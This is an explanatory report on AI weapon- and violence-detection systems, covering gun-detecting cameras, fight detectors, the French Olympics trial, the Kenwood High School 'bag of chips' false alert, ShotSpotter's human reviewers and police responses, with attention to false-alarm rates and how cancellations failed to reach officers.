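The software does detect some guns. Braisted said that Nashville's system had detected guns before the Antioch shooting, according to Gizmodo, which didn't specify in its brief account whose guns they were. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns." This total would be far more useful if the company counted fake and real guns separately. Readers would also need the number of false alarms and misses to interpret it.

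The walk-through scanners that the Nashville district added after the shooting, rather than its cameras, appear to have found the six guns reported there by March 2026. At least one of the guns found that month was inside a backpack. SecurityInfoWatch cites the six finds as evidence that detection works when cameras are well placed.

A few months after the Kenwood incident, ZeroEyes's system mistook a middle schooler's clarinet for a gun and sent the school into lockdown. If the company followed its usual procedure, a human reviewer approved that image too. The mistake is understandable because a clarinet is long, dark and narrow, but students often carry clarinets at school. Marlow says similar systems have confused broomsticks with rifles.

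Independent tests are harder to find than reports of incidents. Beidi Dong, a George Mason University criminologist who co-wrote a 2024 paper on visual weapon detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. In 2024, a Brazilian team searched about 10,500 papers and found only 13 on computer vision for detecting weapons in schools and other public spaces. The team noted a lack of studies in schools and a persistently high number of false positives.

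A district could fill part of this gap itself. Staff could inform the police and then, on a weekend, carry replica guns past each camera at several distances, in daylight and at dusk, and record which passes set off an alert. They should also carry phones, umbrellas and clarinets to check for false alarms. An afternoon of these tests at Antioch would have shown that one camera left much of the cafeteria uncovered, and would have produced the kind of information about distance and lighting that Henin says Omnilert should have disclosed.

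### Laws and public money

State legislators are promoting weapon detection in general more than gun-detecting cameras. The Georgia bill would require detection at the entrances of every public school, and lawmakers in South Carolina and Rhode Island have proposed similar mandates. According to Blad, neither the South Carolina nor the Rhode Island proposal had reached a full vote in either chamber as of March 2026. A Tennessee legislator proposed grants for districts that want to pilot detection systems. These proposals mostly favor scanners, since cameras at an entrance can't find a gun in a bag.

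Funding is less certain than the mandates. Georgia lawmakers said districts could pay for detectors from existing state safety grants, but an official in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, replied that many districts had already committed those grants to school police. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, warns that states may pay for the equipment and leave districts with the ongoing costs of software, upkeep and staff. A law that accepted cameras as an alternative to detectors could push poorer districts toward cameras, which don't need guards at every door. Baltimore County's monitoring service costs $560,000 a year, or about $5 per student.

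Omnilert and Evolv also both have a federal designation under the SAFETY Act, according to The Kansas City Defender. That law limits a seller's liability if its security product fails in an attack that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined to be an act of terrorism. A designation can help sell a product, but it doesn't replace published results from a school.

Schools and transit centers are still adopting these systems. Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software. ZeroEyes has expanded to transit centers in the Las Vegas area and, in August 2026, announced a deployment in Delaware's Caesar Rodney School District with the local police, according to Police Magazine's *ZeroEyes, Advantech & Camden Police Partner to Bring AI Gun Detection Technology* (2026). No federal agency tracks how many schools use AI weapon detection, so the number of schools where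 these systems could fail is unknown.

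## Cameras and microphones that look for violence

Some companies sell software that uses ordinary security cameras to detect fights, aggression or unusual behavior. This is harder than detecting guns, because a gun has a fairly fixed shape, while a fight is a series of movements whose meaning depends on what the people intend. London and France have published detailed accounts of trials of behavior-detecting cameras, but neither trial ended up testing a fight detector.

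### How software recognizes a fight

*From Lab to Field* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that researchers from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte connected to 16 cameras at a community college. The software draws a box around each person, follows that person from frame to frame, and marks joints such as shoulders, elbows and knees to form a moving stick figure. Another program scores how unusual the movements are. The system handles video in batches of 30 frames, or about one second, and sends an alert to a phone only if the score reaches a threshold in three batches in a row.

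Stick figures protect privacy because they have no faces or clothes, but they leave out clues, such as a grin, that a person would use to tell a fight from a game. The three-batch rule filters out momentary errors, though a single punch or shove may end too quickly to trigger an alert.

Other systems measure how each patch of the image moves between frames instead of using stick figures. Fights tend to produce fast, irregular motion in many directions, but so do basketball games.

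Some developers train a classifier to judge whether movement is violent, using clips that people have labeled as fights or ordinary behavior. Footage of real fights is hard to collect, so the clips may show actors instead. For a trial at Willesden Green station, TfL staff spent many days acting out the behaviors they wanted the software to detect. A classifier trained on staged incidents may do worse on real ones, which are messier and often partly hidden by onlookers.

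Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of fights. The Charlotte system learned only from normal movement and gives a high score to whatever differs from it. Rarity is then the proxy for danger, and what counts as rare depends on the place and the hour. The system's crowd counter classed two people in view as "high occupancy" on a weekend but normal at the same hour on a weekday. It also flags any five-second interval in which the number of people is more than two standard deviations above the average for that hour. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 2% of intervals will exceed that limit even when nothing is wrong, which is about 16 flags an hour on a camera that always has someone in view.

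A student doing a cartwheel is also rare, but harmless. In a school where students shove each other every day, shoving may be too common to count as an anomaly.

### Why violence is a harder target than a gun

A clear photograph is usually enough to identify a gun, or at least something that looks just like one, but a clear photograph of one teenager with an arm around another's neck could show an assault, a hug or a wrestling lesson. The difference is whether both teenagers want the contact, which a camera can't measure.

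Better cameras help only up to a point. Suppose a school has 50 bouts of play-fighting for every real fight, and the two look the same on video. Software that catches every real fight will also flag all 50 bouts of play, so at most 1 alert in 51 will be right. As with weapon scanners, changing the threshold can't separate things that look the same. Longer clips would help more, because the seconds before and after often show that the fight is play, but waiting for the later footage delays the alert.

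Software that relies on movement also misses violence that involves little movement. A student who corners another and quietly demands money may hardly move.

Fight detection can still be useful, because play-fighting sometimes turns into real fighting and a teacher may be glad to know about both. But if an alert about "violence" goes to the police, they take it to mean that someone intended harm, which the software had no way to determine.

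### Raised arms at Willesden Green

TfL initially wanted to detect aggression at Willesden Green and settled for raised arms. The cameras' four triggers for crime and antisocial behavior produced 720 alerts during the trial, which ran for about a year:

| Trigger | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Weapons | 6 |
| Smoking and vaping | 4 |

These totals include alerts from staff simulations. TfL reported no weapons incidents, so the six weapon alerts probably came from tests in which a police officer carried a machete and a handgun around the closed station.

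Sixty-six raised-arm alerts in a year is a light burden, even if every one was false. In *Test tube*, an article about TfL's experiments, O'Malley reports that people sometimes set off the alert just by putting their arms in the air, but judges the method "good enough." The trial can't support that judgment, because TfL recorded no workplace violence at the station during it. There were therefore no known attacks on staff for the software to catch or miss. The released review also doesn't show how many of the 66 alerts were simulations, false alarms or real disputes.

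Raised arms make more sense in their other use, as a distress signal for staff. If employees agree that raising both arms means "send help," the software doesn't have to infer intent from the gesture. But using the alert dashboard was voluntary, so staff who raised their arms could not safely assume help would be on the way, although O'Malley writes that they could. Supervisors acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts they received, some of them hours or days late. TfL eventually had the system acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour, which improved the recorded response times but did not bring anyone to the scene.

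Some of the trial's other errors also came from confusing things that look alike. The software mistook children's scooters for e-scooters and had similar trouble with bikes, so TfL switched off both detectors. It also flagged people who followed someone else through a ticket gate on one fare. Many of them were children with their parents, so alerts surged around school hours until TfL excluded anyone shorter than the gate. Height is a decent proxy for being a child, but no comparable measure distinguishes a play-fight from a real fight.

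The system also sent 1,953 alerts about people who had sat on a bench for more than ten minutes. TfL had based some of its time limits on how people behaved before past suicide attempts. Most people on a bench are presumably just waiting, but this weak proxy may still have been worth using, because a needless check does little harm compared with missing a suicide attempt, which can be fatal.

Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using AI to improve passenger safety on platforms* reported in January 2025 that TfL was next looking for places to try software that detects people on the tracks. A person's presence there is a much clearer sign. They are in danger whether they jumped or fell, so the software doesn't have to work out why they are there.

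### Microphones that listen for anger

Before fight-detecting cameras, some American schools bought microphones that were supposed to detect aggression in people's voices. The idea was that anger and fear strain the voice and make it sound rougher, so software could detect a confrontation before it became violent.

The product that Kao and Gillum tested in 2019 reacted to coughs but not to some screams. This would make sense if the software had learned to detect rough sounds rather than anger, because a cough is rough and a high, clear scream may not be. Even a perfect detector of strained voices would flag cheering at a basketball game and miss a threat spoken calmly. Newer products may be better, but a school should ask for test results that include laughter, coughing and cheering before it relies on one.

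### What France tested around the 2024 Olympics

France ran a larger trial before, during and after the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. A May 2023 law let police and transit security use software on live video to protect major sporting and cultural events. A decree limited the software to eight kinds of incident, which didn't include violence. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), reports that staff at RATP, which runs the Paris metro, later asked for software that could detect fights, and that camera operators at SNCF, the national railway, asked for software that could detect violent acts.

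The table gives the committee's verdict on each category, with RATP's figures from the Olympics and the Paris police's figures from the Paralympics:

| Category | Results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area | RATP: 1,546 alerts, 21% false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Moving the wrong way | Police: 21 alerts, none false | Broadly satisfactory |
| Overcrowding | RATP: 346 alerts, 12% false | Broadly satisfactory |
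| Sudden crowd movement | Police: 2 alerts, none false | Uncertain |
| Abandoned objects | RATP: 193 alerts, 78% false | Uneven |
| Firearms | Only the city of Cannes tested this | Uneven |
| Fires | Police: 7 alerts, 3 false | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Police dropped it after setup | Very unsatisfactory |

The software did best when the sign was a position or a direction, but perspective could still cause errors. A person standing safely on a platform might seem to be on the tracks because their head and torso overlapped the rails in the flat image.

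Of the eight categories, falls are the closest to violence, because recognizing them also depends on knowing what happened before. The Paris police's software confused people with objects of about the same size, and in Cannes the software once mistook the sidewalk for a person. Better image recognition could fix those errors, but the software would still have to tell people who had fallen from people who had chosen to lie down. Wintics, which supplied the Paris software, said the software's weakness at detecting falls was known when the company won the contract, so the trial doesn't show how good a fall detector can be.

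Gestures caused trouble too. During the Cannes film festival, an outstretched arm or a person scratching their nose could set off a weapon alert.

The lack of false alarms in some categories is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because operators had set strict thresholds to avoid being overwhelmed by alerts. RATP, for example, set the speed threshold for crowd movement so high that it got no alerts in that category during the Olympics. It is unclear whether the software missed any movements that should have triggered one.

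Most of the correct alerts weren't useful either. The committee separates technical false positives, in which the software is wrong about what is in the picture, from operational ones, in which it is right but nobody needs to know. SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Olympics included 168 technical false positives, many of them caused by station furniture, reflections or puddles. Another 81 were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered the remaining 21 relevant. RATP judged only 14 of its 2,085 Olympic alerts relevant, or about 1 in 150.

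The system in Cannes raised the most alarms, with 37,194 during the film festival. The city's police reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required sending officers. Results improved at later events, after the city chose cameras mounted lower and raised the alert threshold. Police sent officers out for only one alert, at the Christmas market, where they found a blunt sword that someone had won at a fairground stall.

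How often the software led to action depends partly on what counts as an intervention. RATP credits it with 62 "operational interventions." According to the committee, staff passed 62 cases to the security control room for a further check, and only a few led anyone to intervene. The Paris police reported one intervention that would not have happened without the software, and SNCF reported seven.

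The operators' main defense is that unusually many police, soldiers and volunteers were present during the Games, so someone on the spot usually noticed a problem first. This is a good explanation for the small number of interventions, but not for the software mistaking puddles for luggage. The software might well be more useful on an ordinary night in a thinly staffed station.

Nobody knows how much the software missed. The committee wanted staff to test it by leaving bags, simulating fires and walking into forbidden areas, but operators rarely checked for misses. SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed event that its cameras should have caught, but the reports wouldn't include an incident that nobody noticed.

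In February 2025 a French Senate report concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and that there were reasons to extend the trial. Dumortier (2026) notes in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that members of parliament and the committee agreed that the software had not contributed significantly to security at the Games.

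The 2023 law authorized the trial only until March 31, 2025, so any use of this kind after that date depends on later legislation. A report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, discusses the trial's use at the 2030 Winter Games as part of a bill for that event. The original rules banned facial recognition and did not let an alert alone justify a decision about an individual. They also gave police no authority to run fight detection on live video. In June 2024, a judge at France's highest administrative court refused to suspend the data protection regulator's finding that one company's software for detecting suspicious gestures broke privacy rules.

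### Scores on datasets and results in use

Developers usually report how well their software does on standard collections of video clips. Yao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.85 for their anomaly detector on NTU60, a collection in which volunteers act out 60 kinds of movement. AUC is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen abnormal clip as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1.

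An AUC of 0.85 seems respectable, but it doesn't depend on any particular threshold or on how rare fights are. A school can't use it directly to predict false alarms. A rough conversion is possible if the scores of normal and abnormal clips follow bell curves of equal width:

$$TPR = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(AUC) + \Phi^{-1}(FPR)\right)$$

*TPR* and *FPR* are again the true and false positive rates, and *Φ* is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With an AUC of 0.85, software that catches 80% of abnormal clips also flags about 27% of normal ones. If the school raises the threshold until the software flags only 1 in 1,000 normal clips, it catches about 5% of abnormal ones.

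Even at that strict setting, a camera that scored one clip per second would produce three or four false flags an hour. The Charlotte system's three-in-a-row rule would remove many of them, along with some real detections. These numbers are only illustrative, because real scores may not follow bell curves, but they suggest that a system can score well on a dataset and still not be usable as an alarm.

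The Charlotte field test measured speed, so it doesn't fill this gap. Trained participants staged fights in front of a chosen camera, and the researchers timed how long the alert took to reach a phone. The average was 9.3 seconds when the system processed four video feeds and 26.8 seconds with 16. Such delays would matter in a short fight. The researchers designed the staged fights to trigger the system consistently, so the test couldn't measure how many ordinary fights the system would miss.

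They also left the system running for 21 hours with all 16 cameras and for a week with eight. Counting the alerts from those runs and checking the video would have given a direct measure of false alarms, but the paper reports only processing speed and delay. (The 21-hour runs took place during summer break, so even that count would probably have been flattering.)

The French trial suggests some reasons why software performs worse outside the laboratory. The Comité d'évaluation found that the systems' performance on site differed from their performance in the tests that companies had passed before winning their contracts. Cameras hung higher or farther away than those in the training video, and darkness made detection much worse. Operators had set up the system in fine weather, then had to turn some cameras off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics. The later results in Cannes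 suggest that careful setup can recover part of the loss, but it takes time, and a school may not have a technician to do it.

Schools that buy fight-detection software have little independent evidence of how well it works. A maker could start to change this by publishing how many detections its software produces per camera each day, before any reviewer removes the false ones. VOLT AI, whose reviewers check detections by default, should have the records to calculate this. Knowing what the rejected detections showed would also help, because software that mistakes hugs for fights needs a different fix from software that mistakes shadows for them. Buyers should also ask for the detection threshold used for each figure and the time from the first blow to the alert.

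Counting the fights that the detectors miss would require help from schools. A school could list every fight in a semester from discipline records, nurse visits and staff reports, then check which ones happened in view of a camera and how many of those set off an alert. Teachers already write most of these reports, so the study would take little extra work. The school should use real fights rather than staged ones, and it should decide in advance whether an alert for a play-fight counts as correct.

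## People who review alerts before police are called

Omnilert, ZeroEyes, VOLT AI and SoundThinking employ people to check detections before an alert goes further. These reviewers can remove many errors. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. But a reviewer can also approve a mistake, and canceling a false alert helps only if everyone who might act on it learns it was canceled.

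### The reviewer's task

Reviewers have little information. Matthews reports that Omnilert's notifications can include video, enlarged images of the suspected weapon and the alert's current status. A ShotSpotter reviewer gets a short recording and a picture of the sound wave. Neither reviewer can question anyone or inspect the scene in person, and both have to decide quickly, in less than a minute for a possible gunshot.

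How sure a reviewer should be before passing on an alert, like how sensitive a scanner should be, depends on what happens next. A needless check by a colleague does far less harm than a needless visit from armed police, so a first reviewer can reasonably be lenient when a second one will look more carefully. But the second reviewer may mistake the first one's approval for evidence of a gun.

Reviewers also learn little from their mistakes. A school can tell a reviewer that a "gun" was a bag of chips, but if the reviewer dismisses an alert about a real gun that nobody fires, probably no one will ever find out. ShotSpotter's reviewers usually don't find out about false alarms either, because police usually find nothing that settles whether an alert was right.

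### The false alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. They were eating chips and waiting for a ride home when Omnilert's software flagged something in Allen's hand as a gun.

A person at Omnilert then looked at the image and agreed. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held," so the monitoring team verified it and sent it to the school system within seconds, along with a short video and the camera's location. Mitchell said it still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge how understandable the mistake was.

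Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
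| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Allen said that several officers pointed their guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the students' later lawsuit alleges that at least six police cars and eight officers came, and that officers made all four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. It also alleges that one officer explained, "It's the Omnilert," and that another thanked the students for not running away, which "would have been a real problem."

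The police department said its officers had acted appropriately given the information they had. But the department had better information than they did, because its facilitator had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officers arrived.

In the second review at Kenwood, three people looked at the alert and recognized the mistake within two minutes. Omnilert's reviewers may have been less careful, or more lenient because they expected the school system to check. Either way, their error would have taken a few minutes of staff time if the cancellation had stopped the response.

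### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and released its report in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Most of them had no part in deciding whether it was real. The school system says it sends alerts to other administrators and staff only "for awareness," but a principal who gets a picture of an apparent gun at their own school will probably want to act on it.

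The principal followed a link in the text message alert to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could cause someone to miss the text message canceling the alert. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who told her they had already cleared the grounds.

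Investigators also heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. They couldn't verify this because nobody provided attendance logs. They found that the school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training.

The district's spokesperson also seems to have been unsure of the procedure. She first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, but later clarified that administrators are supposed to work directly with the central security office. Given this confusion, it is not surprising that the principal got the procedure wrong while looking at what she thought was a gun.

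Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, did not accept the inspector general's finding that the software had shown no racial bias. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. A finding about the software can't settle that question, because it concerns the principal's own decision.

The Public Justice Center (2025), a civil rights group, had already blamed "adult bias" in a statement a week after the incident. It pointed out that Black students make up 39% of the county's enrollment and 62% of its suspensions. That disparity is a reason to take Davis's question seriously, but it covers the whole district and can't show why this principal made this call. A better test would compare the principal's response with how principals responded to similar alerts about white students.

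### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Omnilert's system sent the alert to 15 people. The principal then passed it to the school's police officer, who called the precinct, which reported it to officers in their cars. The cancellation also went out through Omnilert's notifications, but it wasn't relayed through the rest of this chain.

According to the lawsuit, the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot, which could not show any change in the alert's status. A link to the live alert might have shown that safety staff had canceled it 11 minutes earlier. A phone call has the same weakness, because the caller can only repeat what they know at the time. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related finding that the school system loses control over an alert once police are involved.

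The message also became more certain and more alarming as it was passed along. Omnilert's staff had seen "what appeared to be a firearm." The principal later told parents that administrators had learned a person on campus may have had a weapon, but the officers were looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. The school system stresses that Omnilert's alerts are about objects, not individuals, but the alert that reached the police cars was about an individual. The report, as the school system describes it, also leaves out that the suspicion came from software, which might have made the officers more cautious about believing it.

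Sending each alert to more people makes this kind of failure more likely. If Baltimore County's system had sent 5,000 alerts since 2023, each to 15 people, there would have been 75,000 chances for someone to overlook a cancellation and call the police, compared with 15,000 if each alert had gone to three people. Even if people made this mistake only once in 75,000 chances, the county should have expected about one such incident with 15 recipients per alert.

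But when the gun is real, a short list of recipients leaves out staff in the building who could lock doors or move students. A reasonable compromise would be to send each alert to a few trained reviewers first, and to everyone else only after one of them validates it. At Kenwood, the wider message would have been held for about two minutes and then not sent.

Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert in roughly this way. Its alerts go only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security there, said that "principals are not security experts." He usually sends the principal a picture of the flagged student afterward, and contacts the parents if, for example, the object was a toy gun. Stoddard said the district had had no false positives, but he may not count toy guns as false, so this doesn't mean that every alert involved a real weapon. Baltimore County's spokesperson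 noted that her district is much larger. That is a fair point about staffing, but it doesn't justify sending unreviewed alerts to more people.

### The changes and the lawsuit

About a week after the incident, the district promised to cover Omnilert alerts in its annual safety training. Principals with concerns would contact one of two senior officials, and the police would remind school officers of the procedure for after-hours alerts. By the time the inspector general's report came out, the district had retrained all administrators, and its police partners had also taken part.

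The inspector general recommended training twice a year and a review of how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

The app change is the most promising of these if it keeps an alert's status visible while someone zooms in, because that would remove one cause of the mistake. Training depends on a frightened person remembering the right procedure, perhaps months after the last session. None of the announced changes would ensure that a police dispatcher sees a cancellation.

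On November 17, 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, and individual school and police officials in the county's circuit court. They want damages and an order barring the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, blames "both technological and human errors" in its press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026).

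The basic sequence seems undisputed, because the school system's own timeline includes the cancellation and the principal's later report, but the times differ slightly. The Baltimore Focal's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges police were surrounding the students by 7:21, two minutes before the first officer arrived according to the school system.

The claims about fault are still allegations. The students say that the stop was unlawful, that Omnilert was negligent, and that school officials lacked adequate procedures. They also say the principal never checked whether the alert was still active. She told the inspector general that she had tried to contact safety staff, but published accounts don't make clear whether she did so before or after reporting the alert.

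The complaint also quotes a text message that the principal allegedly sent to staff afterward, saying that a patrol car had rolled through and that the gun was a bag of chips, followed by four laughing emojis. If the quotation is accurate, the message gave her colleagues a very incomplete account of what the false alert led to. Omnilert, the police and the school system declined to comment on the lawsuit.

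Omnilert has said that its system worked as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. That fairly describes what the software did. But the way a phone displays a cancellation is also part of the design, and the inspector general's finding about it weakens the company's defense.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the plaintiffs, proposes a more direct fix for the failed cancellation, in which the dispatch system would log cancellations automatically and dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone. Dispatchers would also tell officers when a call had started with an AI alert. At Kenwood, checking the alert's status would have given the police a chance to stop the response even after the principal's mistake.

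The group also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule needs an exception for people who see a gun themselves. Reviewers can wrongly cancel a real alert, and a principal who can see an armed intruder shouldn't have to wait for the reviewers' permission to call the police.

### Reviewers who can overrule the software

ShotSpotter's reviewers can dismiss an alert or reclassify a sound as a gunshot after the software has labeled it harmless. This lets them correct the software's misses, but also create false alarms.

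In 2021, the company told the Associated Press that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time. It didn't answer when the AP later asked whether this was still true. It also hasn't said how many of the reviewers' changes to the software's classifications went in each direction.

The 10% override rate doesn't show whether the reviewers help. Suppose the software only has to separate gunfire from other noises and is right 90% of the time. If reviewers overruled it exactly when it was wrong, they would overrule it 10% of the time and every final label would be right. But accuracy would fall to 82% if they overruled it on a random 10% of sounds.

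A former police officer wrote a confidential 19-page document for reviewers while supervising one of the company's review centers. The factors it lists include whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether its wave looks like "a sideways Christmas tree," and whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind." But the document lets compelling audio override all the other characteristics.

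The certainty standard measures a reviewer's confidence, and a person can be completely confident and still be wrong. The document also emphasizes speed and decisiveness. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist who specializes in voice recognition, told the Associated Press that mistakes are more likely when people are under great pressure.

The company has a sensible reason to use human reviewers. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about ShotSpotter, said in 2013 that the system sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen." According to Greene, the company likes to hire musicians as well as former soldiers and police officers, and trains them with hundreds of recordings of gunfire and visits to rifle ranges. This should help them recognize gunfire, but they would need just as much practice with fireworks and nail guns to recognize those.

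In a 2022 study, Morrison and six other researchers compared human listeners with a voice-recognition system. Every listener was worse than the system at identifying voices. Gunshots are very different from voices, so this is weak evidence about ShotSpotter, and Morrison said he didn't know whether its reviewers improve on the software. He thinks the company should run a validation study to find out. Tom Chittum, a vice president at the company, said its data from millions of incidents prove that human review adds accuracy. But most of those incidents have no independently known cause, so having millions of them does little to support his claim.

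Researchers could test what reviewers add by giving two groups the same recordings of gunshots and other bangs, all from known sources, and showing only one group the software's classification. Comparing both groups with the software alone would show whether reviewers improve on it. Comparing the groups with each other would show whether seeing the classification makes reviewers more accurate or just more likely to agree with it.

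### Changed classifications in court

The best-known dispute over a reviewer's decision is a 2020 murder case in which a reviewer reclassified a sound from a firecracker to a gunshot. Chicago police accused Michael Williams of shooting a man inside Williams's car. Max writes that no witness implicated Williams, no physical evidence connected him to the murder, and he had no motive. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

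*Shots in the Dark*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, adds that the system first placed the sound about a mile from where police believed the murder had happened, and that analysts later moved the location closer. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence after the defense asked the judge to examine its forensic reliability, so the judge never had to decide whether the changes were valid.

The article describes two other changes. In Chicago in 2018, the system recorded only the two shots that federal agents had fired at a man. Police asked for a second look, and an analyst found five more shots, presumably fired by the man. In New York in 2016, the software classified a sound as a helicopter. After someone contacted the company, an analyst relabeled the sound as gunshots.

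Later changes like these deserve more suspicion than a reviewer's first decision because an analyst who reopens a recording for the police may know what they hope to find, while a reviewer working in real time normally knows nothing about a suspect. But the analyst has more time to study the recording carefully, so the new answer may well be better. The company could keep this advantage and reduce the risk of bias by giving the recording to an analyst who doesn't know what the police suspect or what the first reviewer decided.

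Courts have treated ShotSpotter evidence inconsistently. KTVZ's *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*, a 2021 Associated Press investigation, found that judges had thrown it out in a number of cases. Max, however, argues that judges routinely admit it without the scientific vetting that new forensic methods are supposed to get, and counts more than 200 trials that used it. Chittum cites a similar number, 250 court cases in 22 states, in the company's favor. But letting an expert testify is poor evidence that a method works if the judges didn't test it.

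Defendants have also had trouble finding out how reviewers decide. The company argued for more than a year that the operations document was a trade secret. According to the Cook County public defender's office, this document was the only paperwork the company produced in response to several subpoenas for guidelines, manuals and scientific protocols.

### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it caught the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it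 about two-thirds of the time, even though they knew the gauges were reliable.

These were students in a laboratory, so professional reviewers may do better. But a reviewer who sees a picture with a box around a "gun" is in a similar position, because the box draws attention to the hand and suggests what it is holding. Automation bias could explain why Omnilert's staff and the principal both took the chips for a gun. The image may also really have looked like one, as the company says. The three officials who canceled the alert had also received it as a possible gun, so not everyone accepted the software's label.

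Showing people the image without the label could settle this. If most of them said "gun," the image itself was misleading. If they said "chips" or "can't tell," the label probably influenced the reviewers.

Alarm fatigue leads to nearly the opposite mistake, ignoring a true alarm. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on another task while alarms went off, and varied the share of alarms that were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to that share, so someone whose alarms were true half the time tended to answer about half of them.

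Reviewers who behaved this way would be dangerous, because fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's schools required notifying the police. The safety officials at Kenwood showed no sign of it, and dealt with an alert within two minutes at seven in the evening. Reviewing alerts is part of their job, while the students had another task to finish. The station supervisors at Willesden Green also had other work, and they acknowledged only about 60% of their alerts.

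A warning that the software is often wrong might reduce automation bias, but it could also make a tired reviewer quicker to dismiss a real gun. Airport security addresses both problems with X-ray machines that sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it.

Gun-detection companies could do the same with pictures of real pistols and of phones, umbrellas and snack bags. Reviewers would learn of their mistakes soon after making them, and schools could see how many guns the reviewers miss. The test pictures would have to stay inside the review center, because one that reached a principal's phone could bring the police to a school.

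## What police do when an alert arrives

Police departments usually treat a gunshot alert as a report of a shooting in progress. In Chicago, which used ShotSpotter until September 2024, a police order gave every alert the same priority as a crime in progress involving a firearm. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes that order and what officers did after more than 50,000 alerts.

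Detroit automatically gives alerts its highest priority, as it does 911 calls about gunfire, according to Route Fifty's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026). Bliss, a police official, explained that "we don't know if there's someone shot." That is a good reason to hurry, but the policy also gives a single bang that may not be gunfire the same urgent response as a long burst of gunfire.

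### From the dispatcher to the patrol car

In Chicago, analysts at a police support center saw the alert and reported it to the city's emergency center, which sent a car. Officers with the ShotSpotter app on their phones could also go without waiting for a dispatcher. The order told them to search for victims, evidence and suspects, and warned that "an offender or multiple offenders may be on scene."

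Officers responding to gunshot alerts often know that the report came from microphones, whereas those at Kenwood High School apparently weren't told that software was involved. Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues (2026) transcribed more than 14 million police radio transmissions from 34 cities for *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis*. Officers and dispatchers regularly used the name "ShotSpotter" on the air in Detroit, San Francisco and Philadelphia, which had contracts with the company. They used it only occasionally in Chicago, Los Angeles and Saint Paul, which didn't.

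Hearing the name should help officers allow for a mistake, but nobody seems to have studied whether they do. Researchers could use the radio recordings to help find out, by comparing how dispatchers describe alerts with how they describe 911 calls about gunfire.

Officers prepare to meet someone with a gun. In a Massachusetts case, an officer responding to an alert drew his gun and kept it pointed at the ground as he approached a man. A critic told WDET's *Tracked and Traced* that the system sends police into neighborhoods of color "often on high alert," and that many of the alerts are false.

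A 911 call about gunfire would also put officers on guard, but a dispatcher can ask the caller what the gunman looks like, which way he ran, or whether the noise might have been fireworks. A microphone can't provide that information, so officers may arrive with a location and a number of shots but no description of anyone, which makes everyone nearby a possible suspect.

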